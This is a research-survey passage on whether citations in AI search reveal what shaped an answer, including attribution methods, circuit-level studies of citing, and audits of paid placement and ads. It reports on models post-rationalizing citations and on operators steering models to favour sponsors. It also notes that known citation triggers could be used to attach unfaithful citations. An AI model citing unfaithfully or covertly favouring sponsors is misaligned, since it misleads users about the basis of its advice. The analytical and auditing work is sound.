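In *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), Nematov, Kalai and colleagues compared these methods on questions with ten documents each. They tried every pair to find the two documents whose removal would hurt the original answer most, then checked how many of the two each method ranked at the top. On Natural Questions with the model Mistral 7B, exact Shapley values, which require evaluating about a thousand subsets of the documents, found 80% of these top documents. ContextCite found 73% with 32 subsets and 80% with 64, while leave-one-out found 57%.

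The researchers also built small sets of documents about made-up subjects, so that the models could not answer from memory. One set contained near-duplicates, like reviews A and B. In the idealised calculation, duplicates get equal credit, but in practice whichever document came first got more, even when the researchers swapped the order. In their published example, the model also copied the wording of whichever duplicate came first. The score measures the probability of the exact wording, so part of the extra credit may reflect which document's wording the model copied.

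Another set required combining two documents. One named the most popular actor on an invented planet, and the other gave that actor's salary. Every method gave most of the credit to the document with the salary, though both were needed. In a shopping answer, a shop's page with the price might get more credit than the review that singled out the product. Nematov and colleagues add that the scores alone cannot show whether two documents repeat each other or each supply half of the answer.

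Cheaper approximations have their own weaknesses.

- *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) suggests about ten model calls per document as a rule of thumb for approximating Shapley values, or 200 calls for twenty documents. The approximation assumes that the documents are independent, which the paper calls unrealistic for documents retrieved for the same question.
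- *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up leave-one-out, partly by letting a smaller model stand in for the one under study, but smaller stand-ins reproduce the original scores less well.
- *MaxShapley* (2025) works only from the question, the sources and the finished answer. It agrees with human annotators as well as a standard approximation of Shapley values does, at less than 7% of the cost. That could help an operator share revenue among publishers. But the method never reruns the assistant without a document, so it cannot observe whether the document changed anything.

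How well removal works also depends on what it is used to find out. In *The Laws of Context Allocation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether leave-one-out, which removes one document at a time, could pick out the documents that contained an answer when they were mixed with others on the same topic that did not. It was almost as accurate as when the other documents were unrelated, while scores based on how closely a document matches the question fell to chance. Removal can therefore help distinguish the page that supplied an answer about headphones from other pages about the same headphones.

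They also found that each document's measured influence shrinks as the context grows. They estimate that doubling the number of documents lowers it by a little over a third. An operator could therefore make every source look less important by retrieving more of them, and scores from contexts of different lengths are not directly comparable.

Removal is much worse at telling whether a claim came from a document or from the model's memory. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected context attribution to credit none of the sources when a model answered from memory. Abbas and colleagues tested this on the claims from their false-number experiment. On their scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67 depending on the model. ContextCite, which they ran in full on only one model, scored 0.51. Entailment checks did no better than chance. Abbas and colleagues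 attribute that to models picking citations that agree with what they have written. But the edited passages contradicted the claims from memory, so a checker that compared the numbers accurately should have detected the contradiction.

The headphones example shows why a low score is ambiguous. A and B scored zero under leave-one-out because either could replace the other, but they would also have scored close to zero if the model had already known the answer. Removing every document would distinguish these two cases in this example, but this method scored only 0.62 to 0.75 in the experiment, perhaps because a supporting passage makes even a remembered fact somewhat more probable.

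The most accurate method that Abbas and colleagues tried, which averaged 0.79, compares the model's probabilities at the exact position of the number with and without the documents. But it mainly detects whether the model could have produced the number without the documents, not where the answer came from. Qwen2.5-7B could have done so for 220 of the numbers, yet it followed the edited passages in 191 of those cases. If an operator put a warning on every citation this method flagged, more than half the warnings would be wrong.

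Memory also makes faithfulness a matter of degree. Suppose the brand is famous enough that the model names it with a probability of 0.7 without documents, and 0.9 with A or B. The Shapley value of each review is then 0.1. The three conditions set no minimum effect, so citing the reviews is faithful even though most of the recommendation comes from training. The Shapley value measures the effect of a review relative to having no documents, rather than to the documents an unpaid search would have found, so even an exact value does not show the effect of payment.

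Leave-one-out and ContextCite also require the probabilities the model assigns to its words with different sets of documents, which outsiders can rarely get. Abbas and colleagues note that closed frontier models do not expose them. A tester could instead generate many answers with each set and count how often the product appears. Estimating each rate to within about ten percentage points would take a hundred answers per subset, or 800 for the eight subsets in the three-document example. The tester would still need control over the context.

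### Looking inside the model

Someone with full access to a model can also study its computation directly. One option is to examine attention weights, which determine how strongly the model draws on each earlier word as it writes the next, though Nematov and colleagues point out that researchers still disagree about whether these weights explain a model's behaviour. Other methods use gradients, which measure how much a small change in the input would alter the output. MIRAGE, a method that reads the model's internals, needs only three passes through the model for each claim. Abbas and colleagues list how much computation it uses but did not run it, so their comparison does not show whether such methods can distinguish what a model drew from memory from what it drew from documents.

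van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied the act of citing itself. They asked Llama 3.1 8B simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, and gave it one document each time. In one run the document contained the answer ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda"), and in the other it contained an unrelated fact of the same form. The prompt told the model to cite the document only for information it had taken from it.

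They then used a technique called activation patching. A model has many layers of small components, each producing numbers that later components use. The researchers copied one component's numbers from one run into the same place in the other run, and measured how far this shifted the model toward opening a citation bracket or ending the sentence. A large shift means that the component helps control citing.

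No single component controlled the citing behaviour. Disrupting one attention head in the middle of the model removed more than 60% of it, but restoring a single component usually brought back only 10% to 30%. Citing seems to require several conditions at once, which makes it easier to disrupt than to restore.

One early condition is that the model matches the name "Uganda" in the document to the same name in the question. The question's text was identical in both runs, but changing the model's internal numbers at that one word was enough to restore or break the citation.

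The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive components in producing the citation. One would expect it to be central if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that a citation can come from a shallow process running alongside the one that produces the answer. That would explain post-rationalization, in which the model cites a document because it matches the question, whether or not it used the document to answer.

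Their evidence for two separate processes is incomplete because they mapped only the components involved in citing, not those that produce the answer, and the two sets could overlap. They studied one fairly small model with one document at a time, and their measure cannot always distinguish a stronger tendency to cite from a weaker tendency to end the sentence.

A further experiment does suggest some independence between a model's citations and its answers. When the researchers strengthened the relevant components by 20%, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had missed, with almost no effect on the correctness of its answers. Weakening a set of components by 40% removed 9 of 13 unjustified citations and made its answers slightly less correct. Whoever runs a model could therefore make it cite more or less without changing much of what it tells the user. The adjustment did little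 for harder questions that needed several documents, where the share of answers citing exactly the right set rose from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

If commercial assistants work similarly, a sales page could attract citations by repeating the product names that buyers type into their questions. The experiment did not test this, but van Dort and Heuss warn that someone who knows what triggers a citation could attach unfaithful citations to claims they want to promote.

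### Being cited and shaping the text in live search

Outsiders cannot remove a document from ChatGPT's context or patch the components of Google's models. Studies of live AI search therefore compare the answer with the text of the pages it cites. Zhang, He and Yao (2026), in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, did this for 602 prompts on three platforms. They gave each cited page an influence score between 0 and 1:

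$$I = 0.20\,\min(r/3,\,1) + 0.15\,(1-f) + 0.20\,c + 0.25\,t + 0.20\,\frac{b_2+b_3}{2}.$$

Here *r* is how many times the answer refers to the page, *f* is how far into the answer the first reference comes, and *c* is the share of the answer's paragraphs that the page covers. The other terms compare the wording, with *t* measuring similarity in vocabulary and $b_2$ and $b_3$ measuring overlap in sequences of two and three words.

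| Platform | Average citations per prompt | Average influence of a cited page |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6.9 | 0.27 |
| Google's AI answers | 12.1 | 0.06 |
| Perplexity | 16.4 | 0.06 |

ChatGPT cited the fewest pages, but each influenced its answers much more. A seller who ranked the platforms by number of citations would get almost the opposite order from one who ranked them by influence on the answer. A type of source can also be cited often but have little influence. News sites supplied 31% of ChatGPT's citations, yet across the platforms news pages had an average influence of only 0.07, compared with 0.21 for encyclopedias. Pages that compared options scored 0.14 and other pages 0.09, which may be why comparison articles appeal to companies that sell placements.

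Zhang and colleagues call the score a proxy, and it is a rough one. The first three terms account for 55% of the weight and depend on where and how often the page appears in the answer, so a post-rationalized link that the model repeats in every paragraph would score well. A page that the model read and used but did not cite gets no score. The researchers could download only about three quarters of the cited pages, and they treat their results as a snapshot of platforms that change often.

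The terms for shared wording come closer to measuring influence, but similar text can have a common origin. If five magazines copy a paragraph from the manufacturer's press release and the assistant's answer repeats it, all five will resemble the answer, including any that the model never read. If the model read all five, leave-one-out would score each close to zero, because removing any one of them would change almost nothing. Neither method would show a buyer that the paragraph came from the manufacturer.

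## What accurate citations leave out about paid retrieval

Suppose an assistant's citations were all correct and faithful, and covered every page that shaped its answer. A buyer still could not learn from them why the system chose those pages, or which pages it would have chosen if nobody had paid.

In the example with five reviews, the manufacturer's payment lifts review D, which praises its headphones, above review C, which reports that they start to hurt after three hours. The model reads A, B and D and cites all three. Its answer could get perfect scores for citation recall and precision, because both measures compare the statements only with the pages they cite. C appears in neither the answer nor its citations because the model never received it. The link to D would look the same if D had come third on relevance alone.

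### Removing a review is not removing a payment

The following chances that the model recommends the manufacturer's headphones are invented. They replace the earlier figures and give C's criticism more weight.

| Reviews in the context | Chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| A, B and D (with the payment) | 0.55 |
| A and B only | 0.30 |
| A, B and C (without the payment) | 0.10 |

Leave-one-out attribution removes D and finds an effect of 0.55 − 0.30 = 0.25. That is a fair measure of what D added to A and B. But without the payment the model would have read C in D's place, so the effect of the payment is 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45. The two figures differ by the effect of losing C:

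$$0.55 - 0.10 = (0.55 - 0.30) + (0.30 - 0.10).$$

The first bracket is the gain from adding D, and the second is the gain from keeping C out. Removing D leaves a slot empty that an unpaid search would have filled, and computing Shapley values does not fill it either.

A suspicious buyer faces a similar problem. Suppose the buyer opens D, decides that it is promotional and asks the assistant to answer again from A and B alone. The chance of a recommendation falls to 0.30, still three times what it would have been without the payment, because ignoring D doesn't bring back the warning in C.

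The effect of removing D can also be too high, or miss the payment altogether, depending on what the reviews contain.

| Contents of the reviews | A, B, D | A, B | A, B, C | Effect of removing D | Effect of the payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C criticises the headphones | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| C praises them as much as D does | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C criticises them, and D only repeats A and B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 |

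If C is as favourable as D, the manufacturer has wasted its money, although D looks just as influential as before. If D only repeats the other reviews, it affects the recommendation only by replacing C. An assistant that cited only the pages whose content affected its recommendation would then cite A and B, which it would have read anyway. An accurate list of citations can therefore leave out the page that someone paid to promote.

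Researchers who experiment on a model's context also have to choose between deleting a document and replacing it. *The Injection Paradox* (2026), a study of how altered documents affect earbud recommendations, used a baseline that replaced one document about the brand Edifier with a review of a Sennheiser pair. The researchers then checked whether the substitute had distorted the results. In 50 trials each, two Claude models never placed Sennheiser among their top two recommendations, so the review did not put its own brand in the top two. This check would miss a substitute like C, which changes the answer by criticising a product without promoting another.

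One experiment suggests that displacement may matter less in practice than in the invented example. Chen and Koudas gave the small models behind ChatGPT's and Gemini's developer interfaces fixed descriptions of six brands and asked for rankings. Adding or removing a product changed the order of the others only slightly more than repeating the question did. Displacing a page about a rival product might therefore achieve little. But the experiment did not test the removal of criticism of a product that stays on the list, as happens in the example when D displaces C.

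The order in which the products appeared changed the rankings most. In another test, Chen and Koudas showed the models eight real sources in different orders. ChatGPT's model cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last, while Gemini's model cited it about equally often in every position. A payment that only moved a page up the list could affect some models' answers without removing any other source, and the shopper would see no sign of it in the links.

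### Defining the unpaid baseline

Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the difference between what the system produced and what it would have produced without the intervention. By that definition, the influence here is the full 0.45, not the 0.25 found by removing D.

To measure the payment's effect, someone has to switch the payment on and off. Comparing answers that cite source D with answers that don't would not give the same result, because the system might retrieve D mostly for questions about sound quality, for which the model would have recommended these headphones anyway.

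Retrieval also varies between runs. If, as before, the model receives A, B and D in 80% of runs with the payment and 10% without it, it receives A, B and C in the rest. The chance of a recommendation is then 46% with the payment and 14.5% without it. The payment's influence falls from 45 to 31.5 percentage points because the payment does not always change which reviews the model reads. This figure is an average over many answers. Even the operator might be unable to tell whether the payment changed a particular answer, since the model sometimes receives D without it.

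The baseline also has to remove every payment, not just one. Suppose a rival manufacturer has paid to raise review E from 0.60 to 0.81. If the operator cancels only the payment for D, the model reads A, B and E, and C, with its score of 0.80, is still missing. If the operator cancels only the payment for E, the model reads A, B and D. C returns only when both payments are cancelled, so each manufacturer could truthfully claim that C would have been missing even without its own payment.

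Even without payments, a model may favour a famous brand because of its training, so an unpaid baseline is not necessarily neutral. Qiu and Mei point out that commercial framing and a model's ordinary biases are hard to tell apart because both work through emphasis and omission. They add that most existing quality measures can detect a false statement but not a missing alternative.

Besides payments to the platform, their definition covers platforms that favour their own products and outsiders who manipulate web pages without the platform's help. Qiu and Mei expect all three to have similar visible effects but recommend different responses: disclosure for paid advertising, antitrust enforcement for platforms that favour themselves, and better security against manipulation. The link to D would look the same if the operator owned the magazine, or if the magazine had rewritten the review to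 suit AI systems. A regulator with only the citations could not tell which response was appropriate.

### What a search log would add

An operator could publish more than its citations, as OpenAI does for developers with its "sources" field. That field lists web addresses and labels live feeds of sports, weather and financial data, but OpenAI's guide describes no field for why the search returned a page or whether anyone paid to have it returned.

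Chen and Koudas used this list to study how the system chooses its sources. They sent 651 questions about home internet service to a small OpenAI model 13 times. The system consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited 3. It cited 44% of the pages it ranked first, but only 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th. All 22,315 cited addresses came from its own search, so the system had at least retrieved the pages it cited.

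Even with the ranked list, Chen and Koudas could explain little of the ranking. It correlated only weakly with how closely a page matched the search queries in meaning (0.20) and with shared keywords (0.08). They attribute the rest to signals they could not observe. Those signals may be legitimate, such as a website's reputation, and nothing in the study points to payment, but they could not have observed an advertiser's bid either.

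An outsider could not use an ordinary search engine as the unpaid baseline either. For the same queries, 97% of the pages that ChatGPT's system retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results, and 99% from Bing's top 30. An outsider could therefore learn almost nothing about whether someone paid by comparing the retrieved pages with Google's results.

Ranking scores would help only if the operator broke them into their parts. A log that showed only total scores, 0.82 for D and 0.80 for C, would make D look like the better match. To reveal the payment, the log would have to include the rejected review and list D's relevance of 0.70 separately from the 0.12 that the manufacturer bought.

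### Pages read but not cited

Real citations fall short of the ideal assumed so far. One shortfall is the attribution gap, the pages that a system visits but does not cite. Strauss and colleagues measured it in data from LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same question. The researchers worked as follows:

1. They took 13,929 answers from 11 models and rebuilt the lists of visited and cited pages from the raw logs.
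2. They removed tracking codes from the addresses, so that each page counted only once per answer.
3. They excluded citations that did not match any page in the log.
4. They fitted a statistical model in two parts. One part estimated the chance that an answer left any page uncited, and the other estimated how many pages it left uncited if it did so.

The researchers multiplied the two estimates to get the expected number of uncited pages. They used a standard question about current affairs so that differences in what people asked would not distort the comparison.

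| | OpenAI's GPT-4o models | Google's Gemini models | Perplexity's Sonar models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
| Median pages visited | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Answers with no recorded visit | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |
| Estimated chance of an uncited page | 10.5% | 70.3% | 99.3% |
| Expected uncited pages | 0.18 | 3.04 | 3.12 |

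Sonar's expected gap is smaller than its median gap of five pages because the standard question assumes only five search results, half as many as Sonar usually had. GPT-4o's very small gap probably reflects trimmed logs, since the researchers saw far more visits than the logs contained when they briefly tried OpenAI's search in its ordinary interface.

Questions about shopping and other commercial subjects had gaps 76% larger than other questions, so citations were least complete where sellers have the most reason to pay. The gap also depended on how companies set up their systems. When two models answered the same question, each additional page a model visited added 0.19 to 0.45 citations, and this rate varied more among models from the same company than between companies.

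These figures date from March and April 2025, and citation rates have changed a great deal since. In data that Chen and Koudas collected between June and September 2026, only 16% of Gemini's answers had no citation, compared with 31% of ChatGPT's and 96% of Perplexity's. The two studies used different questions and models. Part of Perplexity's change may also come from the counting method, since Strauss and colleagues accepted numbered references and Chen and Koudas counted only linked addresses.

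If D shapes the recommendation but the answer cites only A and B, the buyer cannot find out that D exists. Some uncited pages may have had no influence, because the model found nothing useful in them. Comparing the pages visited with the pages cited also misses C, which the system never visited because the paid ranking kept it out.

### Products that match no cited source

An answer can also name a product that none of its cited pages mentions. In *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens on the Chinese platforms Doubao, DeepSeek, Tencent Yuanbao and Qwen. They put 614 questions to each platform's website and app three times. They then compared the brands in the answers with those in the cited pages, including brands spoken in videos or shown as words in pictures.

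Of 60,311 brand mentions, 7,855 (13%) matched no cited page. The share was 10% on Doubao's website and 17% on DeepSeek's. It reached 23% for questions about buying local services and 27.5% for extremely vague questions. It was also higher for little-known brands and for answers with few sources.

Chen and Koudas found a much higher share for ChatGPT. In 46% of the cases where it named a brand that the question had not mentioned, none of the cited pages named that brand. The number of sources probably explains some of the difference. The Chinese platforms typically listed 9 to 20 sources per answer, while ChatGPT cited about three, so a brand had fewer chances to appear in one of them.

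A brand can appear in an answer without a source for several ordinary reasons. Chen and Koudas attribute such mentions to the model's memory, and found that ChatGPT was much more likely to name brands that it also recommended without searching. Some of the brands may have come from the roughly 23 pages that ChatGPT consulted but did not cite. In the Chinese study, the software skipped buttons, pop-up windows and page footers, so it may have missed brands that were on the page. That study's researchers belong to the research institute of Aidso, a tool for monitoring AI search, which also collected the data.

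A model might name a brand that no cited page mentions because it learned the brand in training, because it was instructed to favour a sponsor, or because a method like AdSteer raised the probability of the sponsor's name. A missing source is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't show whether the mention was paid for. Payment is also possible when a cited page does mention the brand. On the Chinese platforms, only 8.3% of the brands in the cited pages appeared in the answers, so a cited page usually contains many brands that the model could have named instead. An operator could be paid to favour one of them and still cite a page that mentions it.

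Shopping features can bypass web sources almost entirely. Alibaba's Qwen app sometimes shows product cards from Taobao, which Alibaba also owns. Zhen and colleagues found 395 such cards, and the answers that contained them averaged only 0.4 citations. The cards mostly link to products on Alibaba's own platform. A buyer who wants to know why a product appears has little to check, though none of this is evidence of paid placement.

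Some lists of sources are also too long. On DeepSeek and Tencent Yuanbao, which mark citations within the text, 39% of listed sources never appeared in the body of the answer. A buyer who assumed every listed source shaped the advice might credit an independent review that contributed nothing.

### What citations can still catch

Citations still publicly identify the source, let readers open the page, and leave a record that people can search for patterns. Each of these can expose some kinds of paid influence.

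| Paid influence | What the source's name reveals | What the open page reveals | What many answers may reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bid raises the manufacturer's own page | The manufacturer's interest, but not the bid | Sales copy | An unusual rise in citations |
| A bid raises an independent review | Nothing | Nothing | An unusual rise in citations |
| A bid pushes out a critical review | Nothing | Nothing | The review's disappearance |
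| The manufacturer buys an article on a news site | Nothing | A label, if there is one and the reader recognises it | A news site that keeps promoting one brand |
| The operator instructs the model to favour a sponsor | Nothing | Sometimes, a page that does not support the praise | Recommendations that the sources do not explain |

The source's name is most useful when the party with an interest publishes the page, as with the manufacturer's website. It can also help when an assistant keeps citing a shop that the assistant's operator owns, if the buyer knows about the ownership.

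Opening the page protects the buyer against a different problem, an answer more favourable than its source. Suppose D praises the sound but warns that the battery is weak, and the assistant, following an instruction to favour the manufacturer, repeats only the praise. A buyer who opens D will find the warning. But if D is honest and the assistant summarises it fairly, opening D will reveal no problem.

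Of the three, only a record of many answers might reveal a bid for an independent review. If D suddenly appeared in answers to dozens of questions, or if C vanished from one assistant while others still cited it, someone could investigate. When sources change, recommendations can also change a lot. Tannenbaum compared repeated runs of the same questions and found that GPT models mentioned a brand 40 percentage points more often when they cited the brand's own website, and Gemini models 49 points more often. This suggests that citation records are a sensible place to look for a brand that is gaining favour, though it doesn't prove that the citations caused the mentions.

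Finding a pattern of paid influence takes many answers, because the cited sources change even when no one has paid. Chen and Koudas asked ChatGPT's system the same questions twice on the same day, and the pages it cited overlapped by only 15%. Separating a real change from this variation takes a statistical audit, and a bid on a few rare questions might never affect enough answers for an audit to detect it.

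Citations can show that an AI tool favors certain news outlets, but that pattern can have several causes. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, studied which outlets AI tools cite. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, reports that a single outlet received 34% of each tool's news citations on average. According to IPPR's *Revealed*, Google's AI Overviews used the BBC for 52.5% of news questions and Perplexity used it for 36%, while the BBC was absent from ChatGPT's answers. IPPR needed information about contracts and blocked access, in addition to the citations, to suggest two possible explanations for such differences. Some publishers, such as the Guardian, have licensing agreements with AI companies, and others, including the BBC, have tried to block them.

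## Testing from outside for commercial bias in the choice of sources

People who can't see how an operator ranks sources can still ask its assistant thousands of questions and record what it cites. Researchers and marketing firms have done this with most of the large assistants. They have compared the citations with ordinary search results, the same assistant's earlier answers, and the ads shown beside the answers.

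### Comparing an assistant with a search engine

In early 2024 Strauss and colleagues compared Microsoft's Copilot with Microsoft's Bing search, in the experiment behind their submission to the European Commission. They had ChatGPT list 109 popular electronic products and asked Copilot where to buy each one. For 52 products, Copilot's footnotes included a link to a Bing search, so the researchers knew which query to enter in Bing. They removed ads and image links, cut the longer list of results to the length of the shorter one, and measured the overlap.

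Their measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of items that two sets share by the number of different items in both together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose Copilot links to pages at Best Buy, Bose, Target and Walmart, while Bing lists the same Best Buy and Bose pages along with pages at Amazon and eBay. The two lists share two of six distinct pages, so their similarity is 2/6, or 0.33. The score ranges from 0 for lists with no pages in common to 1 for lists with the same pages in any order.

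For half of the 52 products, the similarity was 0.35 or lower, and the links were the same for only two. When two lists are equally long, a score of 0.35 means that about half of each list also appears in the other.

Strauss and colleagues found no apparent reason for the differences, and payment is only one of many possible explanations. Copilot and Bing may weigh relevance differently, or Copilot may have run other searches that it did not show. In a smaller test, the researchers asked five times where to buy a particular pair of Bose headphones. The Copilot links they listed never included Amazon, which was near the top of Bing's results every time, but included Bose's own site in four of the five runs. A deal with Bose could produce that pattern, but so could a harmless preference for manufacturers' websites. The comparison could also miss real bias, because a payment that raised the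 same page in both products would make their lists more alike.

A larger comparison from 2025 has the same limits. In *AI Mode research*, SE Ranking, which sells search-tracking software, compared the sources in Google's AI Mode with Google's top ten ordinary results for 10,000 keywords. Only 14% of the page addresses and 21.9% of the websites overlapped. But when the company ran the keywords through AI Mode three times in one day, only 9.2% of the addresses matched across the runs. The percentages are not directly comparable, because three lists are harder to match than two. Still, sources that vary this much between runs are unlikely to match a search engine's results closely, whether or not anyone has paid to influence them.

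### Asking the same question again

Measuring how much citations change by chance requires repeating the same questions. For *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Ronald Sielinski of the company IQRush used 200 questions on each of three topics (bird feeders, running gear and multivitamins). In February and March 2026, he sent them to Gemini, OpenAI's SearchGPT and Perplexity once a day for nine days. He then compared every pair of answers to the same question, counting two answers as overlapping if they cited the same website, even if the pages differed.

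| System | Median Jaccard similarity between runs | Pairs citing exactly the same websites | Pairs with no website in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.29 to 0.31 | 0.1% or less | 0.4% to 1.6% |
| SearchGPT | 0.33 to 0.40 | 5% to 8% | 6% to 9% |
| Perplexity | 0.50 | 3% to 5% | 1% to 2% |

The overlap would have been even lower if the comparison had used individual pages, as the Copilot test did. Two runs of a single assistant might therefore have a similarity of about 0.35, the same as Copilot and Bing had. The systems and years differ, so this does not explain the Copilot result, but it does show that the researchers needed to compare Copilot with itself as a control.

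Changes to the web do not account for the variation. Sielinski stored the text of the cited pages, and most of it stayed the same from day to day. In a further test with questions about running gear, repeated every ten minutes for about four hours, *Runner's World* received between 5.3% and 7.7% of Gemini's citations. (The paper reports this Gemini result but also states that rate limits kept Gemini out of the ten-minute test, so the figure needs some caution.)

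Chance can also produce something that looks like a paid campaign. On the first of nine days, National Geographic's website received 3.2% of Gemini's citations about bird feeders (95% confidence interval 2.4% to 4.2%), but its share was close to zero on the other eight. An auditor who sampled only on the first and last days might have concluded that a contract had ended. The confidence interval would not have prevented this mistake, because it covers only chance variation within one day's sample, not changes between days.

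Comparisons over time are weak evidence of payment. In *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads*, the marketing agency Seer Interactive reported that ChatGPT's citation patterns had changed from 1 December 2025, and treated this as a "smoking gun" after OpenAI announced advertising on 16 January. A new model, a change to the search index or an ordinary product test could have had the same effect. Without a comparison group of similar answers that the advertising plans could not have affected, the dates show only that the citation patterns changed before the announcement.

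### How many answers an auditor needs

Repetition can separate a real change from chance if there are enough answers. Suppose an auditor suspects that a payment has raised the share of answers that cite a certain magazine from 20% to 30%. The auditor collects one group of answers, or arm, with the payment and one without it. The usual approximation for the number of answers in each arm is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2},$$

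where $p_1$ is 0.20, $p_2$ is 0.30 and $\bar p$ is their average, 0.25. The number 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so that an ineffective payment would cause a false alarm one time in twenty. The number 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so that the auditor would detect a real rise of this size four times in five. The top of the fraction comes to about 2.93 and the bottom is 0.01, which gives about 293 answers in each arm, or 586 in all.

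| Citation rate without payment | Citation rate with payment | Answers needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | About 293 |
| 20% | 25% | About 1,090 |
| 2% | 3% | About 3,800 |

Halving the rise nearly quadruples the number of answers needed to detect it. The last row matters because most websites receive only a small share of citations, so a payment could increase a little-known site's citations by half and still be hard to detect.

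The formula also assumes the answers are independent. An auditor who asks 30 questions ten times each gets 300 answers, but answers to the same question tend to cite the same sites. If the correlation between such answers were 0.3, the 300 would provide as much information as about 81 independent ones. Asking the same questions in both arms partly solves this problem, because differences between questions then cancel out.

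Sielinski found signs of dependence in real data. SearchGPT's citation pattern shifted over the 200 questions, and the confidence intervals sometimes widened again as more answers came in. An auditor who stopped as soon as the interval looked narrow enough would overstate the result's precision, so Sielinski advises fixing the number of questions in advance.

An auditor who checks many websites at once can also easily mistake chance variation for bias. Gemini cited roughly 150 websites per topic in each of the nine daily samples. If an auditor tested each website for a rise in citations at 5% significance, seven or eight would appear to have risen even if nothing had changed. An auditor should therefore name the suspected site beforehand or confirm any surprising result with new data.

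A journalist or regulator could easily afford to collect 586 answers. It is harder to find a comparison group that the auditor knows to be free of paid influence. Last month's answers may come from a different version of the system, and another company's assistant has a different index. ChatGPT's more expensive plans carry no ads, but they are not a reliable baseline either, because they can use different models and an operator that secretly sold places in retrieval could sell them on every plan.

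### Simulated accounts

Some forms of influence might affect only certain users. To look for them, researchers create accounts that imitate different kinds of people and record what each account is shown, a method called a sock-puppet audit. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) explains that most audits of real platforms use sock puppets or volunteers because the companies do not cooperate. In these audits, researchers can observe only part of the system and have trouble building representative samples.

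Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published the first such audit of ChatGPT's advertising, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, on 5 August 2026. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes the study. The researchers created 91 accounts representing users of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups, based on neighbourhood characteristics. They used 335 prompts to hold more than 127,000 conversations through these accounts, which received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers.

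Accounts from lower-income neighbourhoods were more likely to receive ads. The odds fell by about 2% for each additional $1,000 in median household income, so they would be about a third lower for an account from a neighbourhood $20,000 richer. The researchers found no significant relationship with race, but considered their sample too small to rule one out. They could not determine what caused the income pattern. Advertisers' targeting or differences in the conversations held on the accounts might explain it.

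The ads were clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers, as OpenAI says they are, but this does not show that the answers were independent of the advertisers. The audit examined who sees ads, and *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) presents it that way. To test whether advertisers influenced the answers, the researchers would have needed to know what each account would have read in a version of ChatGPT without advertisers.

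Simulated accounts could help answer the narrower question of whether an assistant cites different sources for rich and poor users who ask the same thing. If it cited more sales pages for one group, the difference would need explaining, but the cause might not be commercial, because an account's location and earlier conversations can also change the assistant's searches. Comparing accounts would not reveal a payment that had the same effect on every user's answers.

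### Whether advertisers appear in the answer above their ad

If operators quietly rewarded advertisers with citations, one might expect those advertisers to appear among the answer's sources. KampaignLab's *Ads Inside AI Assistants* (2026), a marketing article from October, reports that in 88% of cases the advertiser "was not cited anywhere in the answer sitting above it". The article presents this as true of AI answers in general, but the figure comes from an SE Ranking study of Google's AI Mode alone.

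SE Ranking published that study on 14 July 2026 with data from 30 June, according to TechWyse's *Google AI Mode Serves Text Ads on 29% of Commercial Queries*. The study covered 50,032 commercial keywords, all chosen because they were known to be able to trigger a text ad. Search Engine Land reports that 14,733 did. SE Ranking's *An AI Mode ads tracker*, a page that advertises its monitoring software, states that the advertiser's website was also among the cited sources in 11.53% of placements, and the 88% is the share in which it was not.

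Each placement is a single ad, and most AI Mode ad blocks contained two. KampaignLab also describes the result as 88% of keywords, but an answer could cite only one of its two advertisers, so the share of answers that cited neither may well be lower than 88%.

SE Ranking repeated the exercise for ChatGPT, and Deda (2026), in *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, reports the results.

| | Google AI Mode, 30 June | ChatGPT, 23 July |
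|---|---|---|
| Keywords or prompts | 50,032 | 50,006 |
| Share that produced an ad | 29.5% | 25.9% |
| Ads whose advertiser's website the answer cited | 11.5% | 3.6% |
| Ads whose exact page the answer cited | 1.95% | 0.09% |

The correct share of ChatGPT placements in which the answer did not cite the advertiser is therefore 96%. Seer Interactive's *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads* reports a similar result from about two weeks in July, when answers cited the advertiser 3.3% of the time and mentioned it 5.4% of the time.

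These results are good evidence against a simple arrangement in which buying an ad also buys a citation. They also give companies a reason not to buy ads in the hope of being cited. SE Ranking stands to benefit from that conclusion because it sells tools for tracking unpaid visibility, but Seer's similar count makes the ChatGPT figure more credible.

The low overlap cannot show that advertising has no effect, because we don't know how often the same answers would have cited the same companies if they had not advertised. Ads could have nearly doubled an advertiser's chance of a citation, from 2% to 3.6%, and 96% of advertisers would still have been missing. Companies may also buy ads where answers leave them out. Some ads also had no chance of a match. Deda found that 14% of ChatGPT's ads were no closer to the question than a randomly chosen ad, such as an electricity supplier's ad below a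 question about a newspaper subscription.

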